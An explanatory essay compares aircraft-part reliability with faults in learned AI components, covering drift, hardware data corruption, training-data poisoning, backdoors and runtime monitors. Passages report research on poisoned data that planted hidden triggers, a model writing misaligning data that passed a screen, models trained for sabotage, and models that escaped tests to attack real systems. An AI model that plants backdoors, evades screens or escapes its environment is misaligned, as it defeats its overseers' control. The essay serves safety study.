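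Engineers have two main ways around the paradox. They can break parts on a test rig, as manufacturers do with a full-size airframe, or they can study the lesser failures that come before a critical one. Defect reports are valuable because they record these lesser failures, which might include a dozen broken bearings in a fleet that has never lost an engine.

But the lesser failures only help if engineers know how often they lead to the critical one. Ten bearings had broken on MD-11s without the loss of an engine. If each broken bearing leads to a loss with probability p, the chance of no losses in ten is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches 26%. So engineers could not rule out from these ten cases that one broken bearing in four would lead to the loss of an engine.

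Even that overstates the evidence. Mechanics replaced those bearings when they found them, so nobody saw how long the lugs would have lasted. Good maintenance had removed the data here too, one step earlier. The bent and cracked lugs were more informative than the count of escapes because they showed the damage progressing toward the critical failure.

Resnikoff's argument about failure data applies where a failure is both rare and unacceptable. Some maintenance specialists take it too far when they cite it to argue that collecting such data is pointless. Most failures are not critical, and after studying them the US Navy cancelled many needless overhauls.

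### Why testing cannot settle the matter for software

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a good test cannot settle software's reliability once and for all, even though software does not crack or wear. A program always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state, but in flight the inputs arrive in unpredictable combinations, and a fault causes trouble only when one of the wrong combinations occurs. From the outside, such failures look random and have a rate, so the arithmetic for aircraft parts applies to them too.

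Butler and Finelli considered a program that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

One shortcut they considered was to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix faults, and to project the trend forward. But the projection would have to extend to failure rates far below any the testers had observed, and a repair can introduce a new fault.

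Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the aircraft compare their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers can confirm the failure rate of each version by running it for 300,000 hours without a failure. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

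A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already given evidence that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, apparently because different people find the same parts of a problem hard. To show that two particular versions are independent enough, testers would have to measure how often the two fail together, which would again require billions of hours of testing.

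Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should believe after watching a program run for n hours without failure. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that it survives another m hours is:

n/(n + m)

After 1,000 good hours, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million. Anyone confident about the next million must have been confident before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini thought such confidence usually came from the quality of the development process, and that the evidence linking process to failure rates was much too weak to support a figure like one failure per billion hours.

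Airliners have depended on software for decades, and it has very rarely caused a crash. That record is evidence of safety, but even 100 million hours without such an accident on one aircraft type would show only that the rate is below 3 per 100 million hours, an upper limit 30 times the usual target. The evidence would also come only after the type had carried passengers for all those hours. In practice, regulators ask for a more demanding development process where a software fault would be more dangerous, rather than a measured failure rate.

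Strigini later helped develop a more hopeful argument. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), he and Andrey Povyakalo considered the chance that a program has no dangerous faults, which is plausible if the program is small and engineers have checked it by mathematical proof. Suppose the engineers can justify a 90% chance that it has none. After n hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next n hours is then at most 2.6%, however often a faulty version would fail. The observer with no opinion would have put it at 50%.

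Most of that improvement comes from the 90%, which flight hours cannot provide. The hours also count only for the software version in use at the time. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft receives new software every six months, each version accumulates 1.5 million hours, enough to show a rate below one failure per 500,000 hours. To count hours from earlier versions, the developer would have to show that the changes cannot affect anything dangerous.

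## How learned components fail

A mechanical part can fail from wear, a random shock or a built-in fault. Wear is damage that builds up with use, such as the fatigue that makes a bearing flake. A random shock is a sudden load that would break a new part as easily as an old one, such as a large bird hitting a fan blade. A built-in fault is present when the part enters service. Many failures combine these causes. The contaminated discs in the geared turbofan had a built-in fault, but they broke only after a crack had grown from it over repeated flights.

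Learned components fail almost entirely from built-in faults. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input. If the developer freezes the weights after training, neither use nor an unusual input can damage the network. As with other software, its hazard rate depends on how often difficult inputs arrive, not on its age. A network that misidentifies a runway in low sun may identify the next one correctly, but it will misidentify the first again if given the same image.

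### Why performance still changes

Suppose an airline uses a network to estimate the remaining life of engine bearings from vibration readings. Its predictions can get worse in four ways:

- The inputs shift. The airline starts flying from a hot, dusty airport, and its engines vibrate in ways that were rare in the training data.
- The surrounding system changes. Mechanics fit a new type of sensor that gives lower readings for the same vibration, or the manufacturer redesigns the bearing so that it lasts longer at the same vibration.
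- The developer updates the model, and the new version makes mistakes that the old one did not.
- A rare input triggers a fault that was there from the start.

The redesigned bearing is especially easy to miss because the readings look the same as before, but what they imply about the bearing's condition has changed. Statisticians call this "concept drift", and they call a change in the inputs alone "covariate shift". *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives hospital examples of both. New laboratory instruments shift the test values a model receives (covariate shift), and new treatment guidelines change what those values imply for the patient (concept drift).

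Updates are hard to judge because a model can improve on average and still get worse at particular tasks. If one version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and the next gets 970, the new version may have fixed 40 errors and introduced 20. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4 once argued over whether it was getting better or worse, and the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who co-wrote a study of the question, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that a general answer is very difficult to give. OpenAI said GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 and earlier versions on the company's internal tests, but the company had not released results for every update.

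A learned component can fail on a rare input even when neither the world nor the model has changed. If one flight in a million produces a combination of readings that causes the failure, an airline that makes 3,000 flights a day will encounter it about once every 11 months. The first time it happens, engineers may look for a recent change and find none.

### Processors that age

The hardware that runs a network does wear. Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty processor produces a wrong result without any error signal, which makes it a hidden failure. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components and manufacturing defects among the causes, and heat and heavy workloads make it more likely. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) reviews earlier experiments which found that ageing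 circuits can miss their timing and gradually lower a network's accuracy. An airline could therefore see a network become less accurate even though its weights and inputs had stayed the same.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,000 machines at Meta are affected. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such processor each would have about one affected aircraft, but this is only a rough guide because data-centre machines differ so much from aircraft computers.

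The effect of an error in a stored weight depends on which bit it changes. Computers often store a weight such as 0.5 as 32 bits. An error in the last bit changes this weight by less than a ten-millionth, while an error in the most influential bit turns it into a number 39 digits long. Engineers often test a system's tolerance for errors by flipping one bit at a time, but this may be unrealistic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in a simulation of faults in a graphics processor. The simulation took more than three million simulator hours.

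Corruption during training can do more lasting harm than corruption in service. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), Google's Gemini team estimated that such events could affect its training every one to two weeks. Some of these errors fade as training continues, but others bias later updates and do permanent damage. A worn processor in a data centre can therefore cause a fault in every copy of the trained network, even copies that run on sound hardware.

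### How fast performance declines

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how models decline with age across several industries. They paired four types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They simulated thousands of deployments by training each model on one year of data and testing it on later data. Errors grew with time in 91% of the 128 pairs. In some pairs they grew steadily, while in others they stayed flat for a year or more and then jumped. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors got much larger.

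Vela and colleagues call this "AI aging" and argue that drift in the data cannot fully explain it, partly because one model could fail on a dataset where another stayed accurate. The name is misleading, because a model with fixed weights can only do worse if something about the data has changed. Their result better supports the view that a change too subtle to notice on a chart can make one model fail while another stays accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions hospitals that decline is a risk rather than a certainty, and that the 91% does not predict the share of pathology tools that will decline.

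In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked four systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert limits. The table gives the AUROC and calibration slope for each system. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

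| System | AUROC before use | First six months | Later | Slope before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis models still ranked patients almost as well as before, but the risks they reported were already unreliable, which matters when staff act on any risk above a fixed limit. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. An aircraft network is less exposed to changing paperwork than a hospital model, but aircraft sensors also drop out and their data arrive late.

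Part of the hospital decline may come from the models' success. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert counts as a false alarm. This could only happen once the hospital started using the models, which is also when their calibration began to worsen. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a system's use can influence the recorded outcomes, and an observational study cannot easily separate this effect from a real decline in the models' performance.

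Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, avoided this problem by testing a model on old records. They trained it on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then used it to predict which of 455,496 later patients would need admission. Its average AUROC from 2018 to 2023 was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the original period. But its forecast of the number of beds needed went from almost exact to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day, so a bias of 3.6 percentage points in each patient's predicted chance of admission would cause an error that large.

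Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. The retrained models' forecasts still got worse over the years. Williams and colleagues suggest this happened because each retraining also used all the earlier records, so recent changes made up too small a part of the training data.

How a model is built can affect how much accuracy it loses as much as its age does. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared eight-year-old models of suicide risk with newly trained ones. The older models' AUROC was more than 17% lower under two training methods, but only about 5% lower under the most stable one. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many types of network on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and scientific abstracts. The networks that were most accurate on data from their own period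 tended to decline fastest, because they relied on details that later changed, such as hairstyles. Networks pretrained on broad data were less accurate at first but declined more slowly. A buyer who picks the model that scores best on current data may therefore get the one with the shortest useful life.

A learned component can deteriorate even faster when someone is trying to defeat it. Malware often contacts its controllers through web addresses that a program generates, and criminals keep changing the program. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors trained on addresses from 2023 deteriorated rapidly within one or two years.

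A model's score can fall because the data have become harder for any model to predict, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle point out in *Tracking Adaptation Time*. Comparing the old model with a freshly trained one helps to separate this explanation from a fault in the model. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The gap between them widened over time, so harder data could not have been the only cause.

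### Faults that arrive with the training data

Manufacturers inspect incoming metal before making parts from it. Developers similarly screen training data for harmful or incorrect examples, but a few bad examples are easy to miss. Earlier experiments cited in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that about 250 poisoned documents could give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number needed was about the same for models of very different sizes, however much clean data the developers added. If inspectors read 10,000 documents chosen at random from a training set of 10 million, there is a 78% chance that they will see none of the 250.

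Developers therefore use software to screen every document. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) tested how well this works at the AI company Anthropic. They asked its model Claude to write training data that would pass a screen similar to Anthropic's own but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers do not want. Claude could practise against the screen and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

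The contest favoured the attacker, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment shows that harmful data can pass such a screen, but not how often this would happen by chance. The examples that got through could also help developers improve screening, because they can be used to test the next version.

Clarke and colleagues found a harder problem in November. In their main experiment, a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, produced 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without the name, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

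No inspector could have found the fault by reading the lists, and a developer who trained a trial model on the suspect batch alone would also have missed it. The clean data brought out the fault's effect, although engineers normally expect clean material to dilute a contaminant.

Clarke and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. In the suspect batch, the name always appears with a request for numbers, so training can link the German to either, and it tends to link it to the request. Ordinary lists show that requests for numbers do not go with German, so the name is the only remaining link.

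A similar fault could arise by accident in aircraft data. Suppose a workshop has recorded flaking bearings as healthy, but only on aircraft with one brand of sensor. A network trained on those records alone would treat flaking as healthy on every aircraft, and almost any test would reveal the mistake. If the developer adds correct records from other brands, the network may learn that bearings with the first brand of sensor are always healthy, and it would then pass every test that used the other brands. Clarke and colleagues found much the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. After training on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch in the corner, the network misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

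The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that asked for the cheating. On general questions under the same instruction, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. Adding clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%, but had almost no effect under a normal instruction. These figures come from the worst point in each training run, so they are somewhat high. They are also hard to compare with other studies' results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate depends on the data, the model and the training set-up, and that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

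The study used only small language models, and the researchers constructed the bad data themselves. Nobody yet knows how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. But the result is enough to rule out assuming that separately approved batches of data are safe to combine.

### Two engines and two copies

A twin-engine aircraft can survive an engine failure because the other engine will almost certainly keep running. If each engine fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The same calculation applies to two versions of a program that fail independently.

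Now suppose an aircraft carries two copies of one network, and an input that makes the network fail arrives once per 100,000 hours. If both copies receive that input, both fail, so they fail together 100,000 times as often as the two engines do. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a defect or a trigger. The second copy protects against a broken processor but not against a fault in the weights.

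Two engines can also fail from a common cause, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Two copies of a network, in turn, may not fail together every time. If each has its own camera, the second may get a slightly different view and identify the runway correctly when the first does not. If that happened in half of the first copy's failures, both would fail together once per 200,000 hours. This is better than with identical inputs, but still 50,000 times as often as if their failures were independent.

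Every aircraft with that network also has the same fault. Defective discs reach a dangerous number of flights at different times, so engineers have some chance to remove the rest after the first one breaks. But the condition that triggers a network's fault can occur across the whole fleet on one day, for instance when a supplier changes the format of an airport database.

Using two different networks helps only if their faults differ, and networks from different companies may have learned from the same data. Clarke and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4b-it on old-fashioned American bird names, again linked to the name Michael, together with modern bird names linked to other people. When "Michael" asked general questions, both models often answered as if they were living in the 19th century, Qwen 72% of the time and Gemma 77%. The program that judged the answers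 was lenient, but both rates were far higher than the rates for other names.

The two models sometimes differed. When Clarke and colleagues trained them on about 100,000 lists of numbers from the German-speaking model and no clean data, Gemma answered "Michael" in German 74% of the time in one run, while Qwen never exceeded 4%. Comparing different networks can therefore reveal some of their faults, but a developer would have to measure how often they fail together, as with separately written versions of ordinary software.

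### Looking for the cause

A mechanic can take apart a gearbox and find the crack. An engineer can also read every weight in a neural network, but no single weight is broken. The fault usually lies in the combined effect of many weights, most of which also help produce correct answers on other inputs.

A network's failure is easier to reproduce than a gearbox's if the aircraft saved the input and the developer kept the same version of the model. Engineers can rerun the input as often as they like, changing one part at a time to find what triggers the failure. If the network gives the right answer when they run the saved input on another processor, they should suspect the original hardware. These tests can identify the trigger, but they don't explain why training made the network respond to it.

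Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. Their strongest results come from experiments that change those calculations. In one study, researchers compared language models before and after training that made them misaligned, and found an internal pattern associated with a "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model they examined. They could make a model's behaviour worse by strengthening the pattern and better by weakening it, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the misaligned behaviour.

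Those researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion weights without using the triggers. They added a pattern derived from six general questions to each model's internal signals, but this worked no better than adding random patterns. A pattern derived from the trigger worked better, although a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. They tested one method on fairly small models, so other methods may do better.

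Auditors can also search for bad behaviour without knowing its mechanism. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that AI agents uncovered hidden goals in test models. In a later test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models, three of which other researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit caught all three and cleared the two harmless ones. With so few models, the detection rate is very uncertain. An audit that caught 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide their behaviour.

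Training-data attribution searches the training data for the cause of a failure. It estimates how much a network's output would change if the developer removed a given example and retrained the network. This works best when a few examples strongly influence an output, as when a network repeats a mistake from a single document.

It works poorly for faults like the one Clarke and colleagues found. Removing one of the 5,000 suspect lists would change almost nothing, so a method that scores examples one at a time would score each list near zero. Removing all the suspect lists would eliminate the fault, but so would removing all the ordinary ones, so an investigator could not blame a single set of examples. If a processor error during training had caused the fault, the data would contain no trace of it.

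This uncertainty makes it hard to decide what else needs attention. Pratt & Whitney could use serial numbers to find other discs made from the suspect powder. A developer can keep equally good records of which data went into which model, but cannot tell from them which other inputs trigger the fault or whether another model trained on the same data has it.

The most convincing test is to remove the suspect data, train the network again and see whether the fault disappears. Clarke and colleagues could do this many times because their models were small. For the largest models, the cost of training makes even routine retraining impractical, according to *Temporal Generalization*. Retraining once would also not be enough, because training starts from random choices and the fault might disappear by chance.

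## Monitoring learned components in service

Engineers who cannot find every fault in a network before it enters service can still watch for trouble while it operates. They can use a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks for trouble and raises an alarm or switches to a backup when it finds any.

Researchers have tested many such monitors on vision-based landing. A camera takes pictures during the approach, a network finds the corners of the runway in each picture, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres. They also note that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the network's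 input, its output and the internal features it computes in between.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The simplest monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions the network was designed for, which engineers call the operational design domain. For landing, these might include being within 3 nautical miles of the runway and banking by no more than 10 degrees. Satellite navigation and motion sensors can confirm both without using the picture.

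Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each input differs from the training data. One method measures a few properties of every training picture, such as brightness, and records the usual range of each. The monitor then rejects any new picture with a property outside its usual range.

More complex inputs may need an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. It learns only from the training data, so it usually reconstructs similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a system that includes an autoencoder and identifies lamps connected to an aircraft's electronics by measuring their voltage at several currents.

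Suppose a lamp gives 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 volts, and the autoencoder reconstructs 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The score is the average squared difference, about 0.003. If someone connects a motor by mistake, the readings might be 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0 volts and the reconstruction 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3. The score is then 1.6, nearly 500 times as high.

As with GE's gearbox scores, a high score does not necessarily mean a failure. Networks handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and get some familiar ones wrong, so engineers have to test how well the score predicts errors.

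### Setting a limit from 99 scores

Monitoring also requires a threshold score above which an alert is triggered. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past data, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

Suppose engineers collect 99 scores from normal operation and set the alarm limit at the 95th smallest. If nothing distinguishes the next score from normal operation from those 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined set. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5% on average, or lower if some scores are tied.

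In general, for n past scores and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the limit is the kth smallest score, where:

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

Limiting false alarms to 5% of flights requires at least 19 past scores. At that rate, an airline with 3,000 flights a day would get 150 false alarms a day, so it would want a much lower limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 flights would require at least 9,999 scores.

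This false-alarm rate holds only on average, because any particular set of 99 scores may happen to be unusually high or low. Nine times out of ten, the actual rate will be between about 2% and 9%. With 999 scores and the limit at the 950th, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the old. If the 99 scores come from summer, 30% of harmless winter pictures might exceed the limit and cause false alarms. And 99 pictures from a single approach are nearly identical, so they give little information about the next approach.

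Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gives each picture a random score would have the guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 5% of the network's failures. A good monitor with the same limit might catch 95%. Engineers can tell the two apart only by testing them on failures, which are scarce.

The same method can put a margin around a network's answer. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the box a network draws around the runway. Engineers could measure how much each of 99 boxes has to grow to contain the whole runway, then enlarge every new box by the 95th smallest amount. On average, at least 95% of the enlarged boxes will contain the runway. This guarantee does cover errors, but the failures could all occur in fog, when pilots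 most need the system.

### Checking the answer against the runway's shape

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to give a position for each runway corner and a standard deviation, σ, for its likely error. The training penalises a poor estimate of either. In its standard form, the penalty for an error of e pixels is:

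e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 7.3 if the network predicted a σ of 0.5, 1.2 if it predicted 2, and 2.3 if it predicted 10. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of the network's actual errors.

Uncertainty is calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as the network predicts. If the predicted errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of the actual errors should be within one standard deviation (σ). Valentin and Katz's network came close on held-out pictures but was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also warn that calibration holds only for the kind of data the network handles well. On an unfamiliar picture, the network may be badly wrong and still give a small σ.

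They therefore added a check that does not rely on the network's confidence alone, adapted from one that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal:

1. The network locates the four corners, which gives eight coordinates.
2. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit them. These are only six numbers, so the eight coordinates will not fit exactly unless they are consistent with the runway's known shape.
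3. The software calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the network's answer.
4. It divides each difference by the network's σ, then squares and adds the results, with a correction for having fitted the position to the same data.

Fitting six numbers to eight coordinates leaves two independent checks. If the errors match the predicted uncertainty, the chance that the total exceeds x is e^(−x/2). A limit of 9.2 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A total above 30 would occur by chance about 3 times in 10 million.

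The researchers tested the check by altering the network's answers for 1,261 pictures, moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place. The totals for the altered answers were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can catch a large error in the position of part of the runway, but all the errors were artificial and of one kind.

The check gets weaker when the corner errors are correlated, and it fails if all the corners shift together. For example, the network might mark the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. The corners would fit the known shape perfectly, but the calculated position would be wrong by the distance between the runways. This concern is realistic because about 64% of the pictures in LARDv2, the 2026 study's dataset, came from airports with parallel runways. The researchers painted a coloured square in the corner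 of each of these pictures to tell the network which runway to find.

### Looking inside the network

The 2026 study tested a monitor of a landing network's internal features. The researchers broke the network's internal signals down into 512 recurring patterns. LARDv2 contains pictures from a flight simulator and three sources of aerial imagery. A pattern that appeared about equally often in all four sources probably represented something about runways, such as an edge or a painted marking. A pattern that appeared mainly in one source was more likely to represent that source's colours or texture.

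The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge from the patterns present in a picture whether it contained the features the network needs. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, the classifier distinguished pictures with a runway from pictures without one with an AUROC of 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. An engineer can look at examples of all 34 patterns, which is an advantage over an unexplained score.

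Every negative example was a picture with all four runway corners out of view, so the test shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway but not whether it can detect a corner placed five pixels too far left. The network's reliance on runway-related patterns also failed to explain its accuracy. Two versions relied on these patterns to almost the same extent, 82% and 80%, yet their average errors were 4.4 and 7.4 pixels.

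### How many real errors the monitors catch

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test, because they counted a network's own errors. They trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways to draw a box around the runway. They then tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, counting an answer as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The network got 20.2% of the test pictures wrong.

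The first of the three monitors checked the aircraft's position and angle. The second measured four properties of the picture, including brightness and saturation. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct answers in training. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all 2,212 pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected pictures that were errors |
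|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected many pictures to do so. Random rejections would also be right about 20% of the time, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance. With all three in use, 18% of the accepted answers were still wrong, compared with 20% without any monitor.

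The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first monitor, whose main purpose is to keep the network within its approved conditions, even if it would make no error outside them. Dario and colleagues also chose simple methods to illustrate each type, but they still conclude that such monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

The monitors behaved differently when the researchers damaged the pictures. With medium defocus blur, the network got 42% of the pictures wrong, and the picture-properties monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network got 39% wrong, and the same monitor caught only about a sixth of the errors, probably because this blur changes the four properties less. The internal-values monitor, the most selective one on ordinary pictures, caught 6% of the errors caused by medium noise. A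 buyer who saw only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong monitor.

An aircraft takes many pictures during an approach, so it can reject some of them. But as with repeated crack inspections, a second picture helps much less if the same patch of fog affects both.

### Switching to a backup

A monitor prevents harm only if its alert leads to a safe response. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a complex controller and hands control to a simpler, verified backup while the backup can still save the aircraft.

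Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force had begun using in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

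The difficult part is deciding when the backup should take over. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to predict whether the backup could recover safely if it took over now, and hand over control while it still can. Acting much earlier would interrupt pilots who are in no danger.

This design is attractive for learned components because its safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup and a model of how the aircraft moves, but not on the network. The developer can therefore retrain the network without verifying the rest again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and they warn that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs too much from the model.

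A newer version mixes the two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly. A number between 0 and 1 determines how much control the backup has. It is 0 in normal flight and rises as the aircraft approaches a limit on altitude, position or g-force. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested the system on a modified F-16. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, the pilot tried to break the limits, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. Fourteen successes alone could not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five, so the case for the system rests mainly on the mathematical proof behind it. The flights also tested it with a human pilot, not a neural network.

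Researchers have tried runtime assurance on networks that steer aircraft on the ground. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a network estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the taxiway's centreline and which way it is pointing. Researchers on the Assured Autonomy project added a monitor to Boeing's experimental taxiing system, gave the network a simulated defect and showed that the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim, which is for the surrounding system to keep any unexpected behaviour by the network from affecting safety.

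Taxiing is a relatively easy case because the aircraft can usually stop. During a landing, the backup might be to climb away and try again, which uses fuel and may lead back into the same fog. The monitor also needs position data that doesn't come from the network. The F-16 could compare its position with a terrain map, but a landing system that locates the runway only through the network has no comparable independent check. If it had an equally good second source, it might not need the network.

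### Watching a general-purpose model

Large language models are harder to monitor than a landing network. Users ask them about nearly everything, so unusual requests are common, and the models' answers can't be checked against a known shape such as a runway's. When a model works as an agent, taking actions such as running code or filling in web pages, developers usually have another AI model review those actions and the reasoning text behind them. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

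A monitor can act before or after the model does. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that detects when a model under test tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles runtime assurance in which the backup is to stop the task.

Anthropic also searches records of past work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during security tests and attacked real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and comparing models with one another would not have revealed this common cause. Even with a false-alarm rate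 of 1 in 100,000, a scan of 481 million transcripts would produce about 4,800 false flags.

Developers can limit the harm from an undetected fault by releasing a model in stages. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and a new version has a harmful fault that appears once in a million. If the developer gives the new version 1% of the conversations, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing within three days, with about three cases expected. A full release would have produced about 300 in the same time. But if monitors detect only one case in ten, the first stage has to last 30 days for the same chance of detection.

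A company that runs a model on its own computers can roll all its users back to an earlier version far faster than an airline can replace a part across a fleet. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and rollback does not undo an email already sent, a purchase already made or an attack already carried out.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

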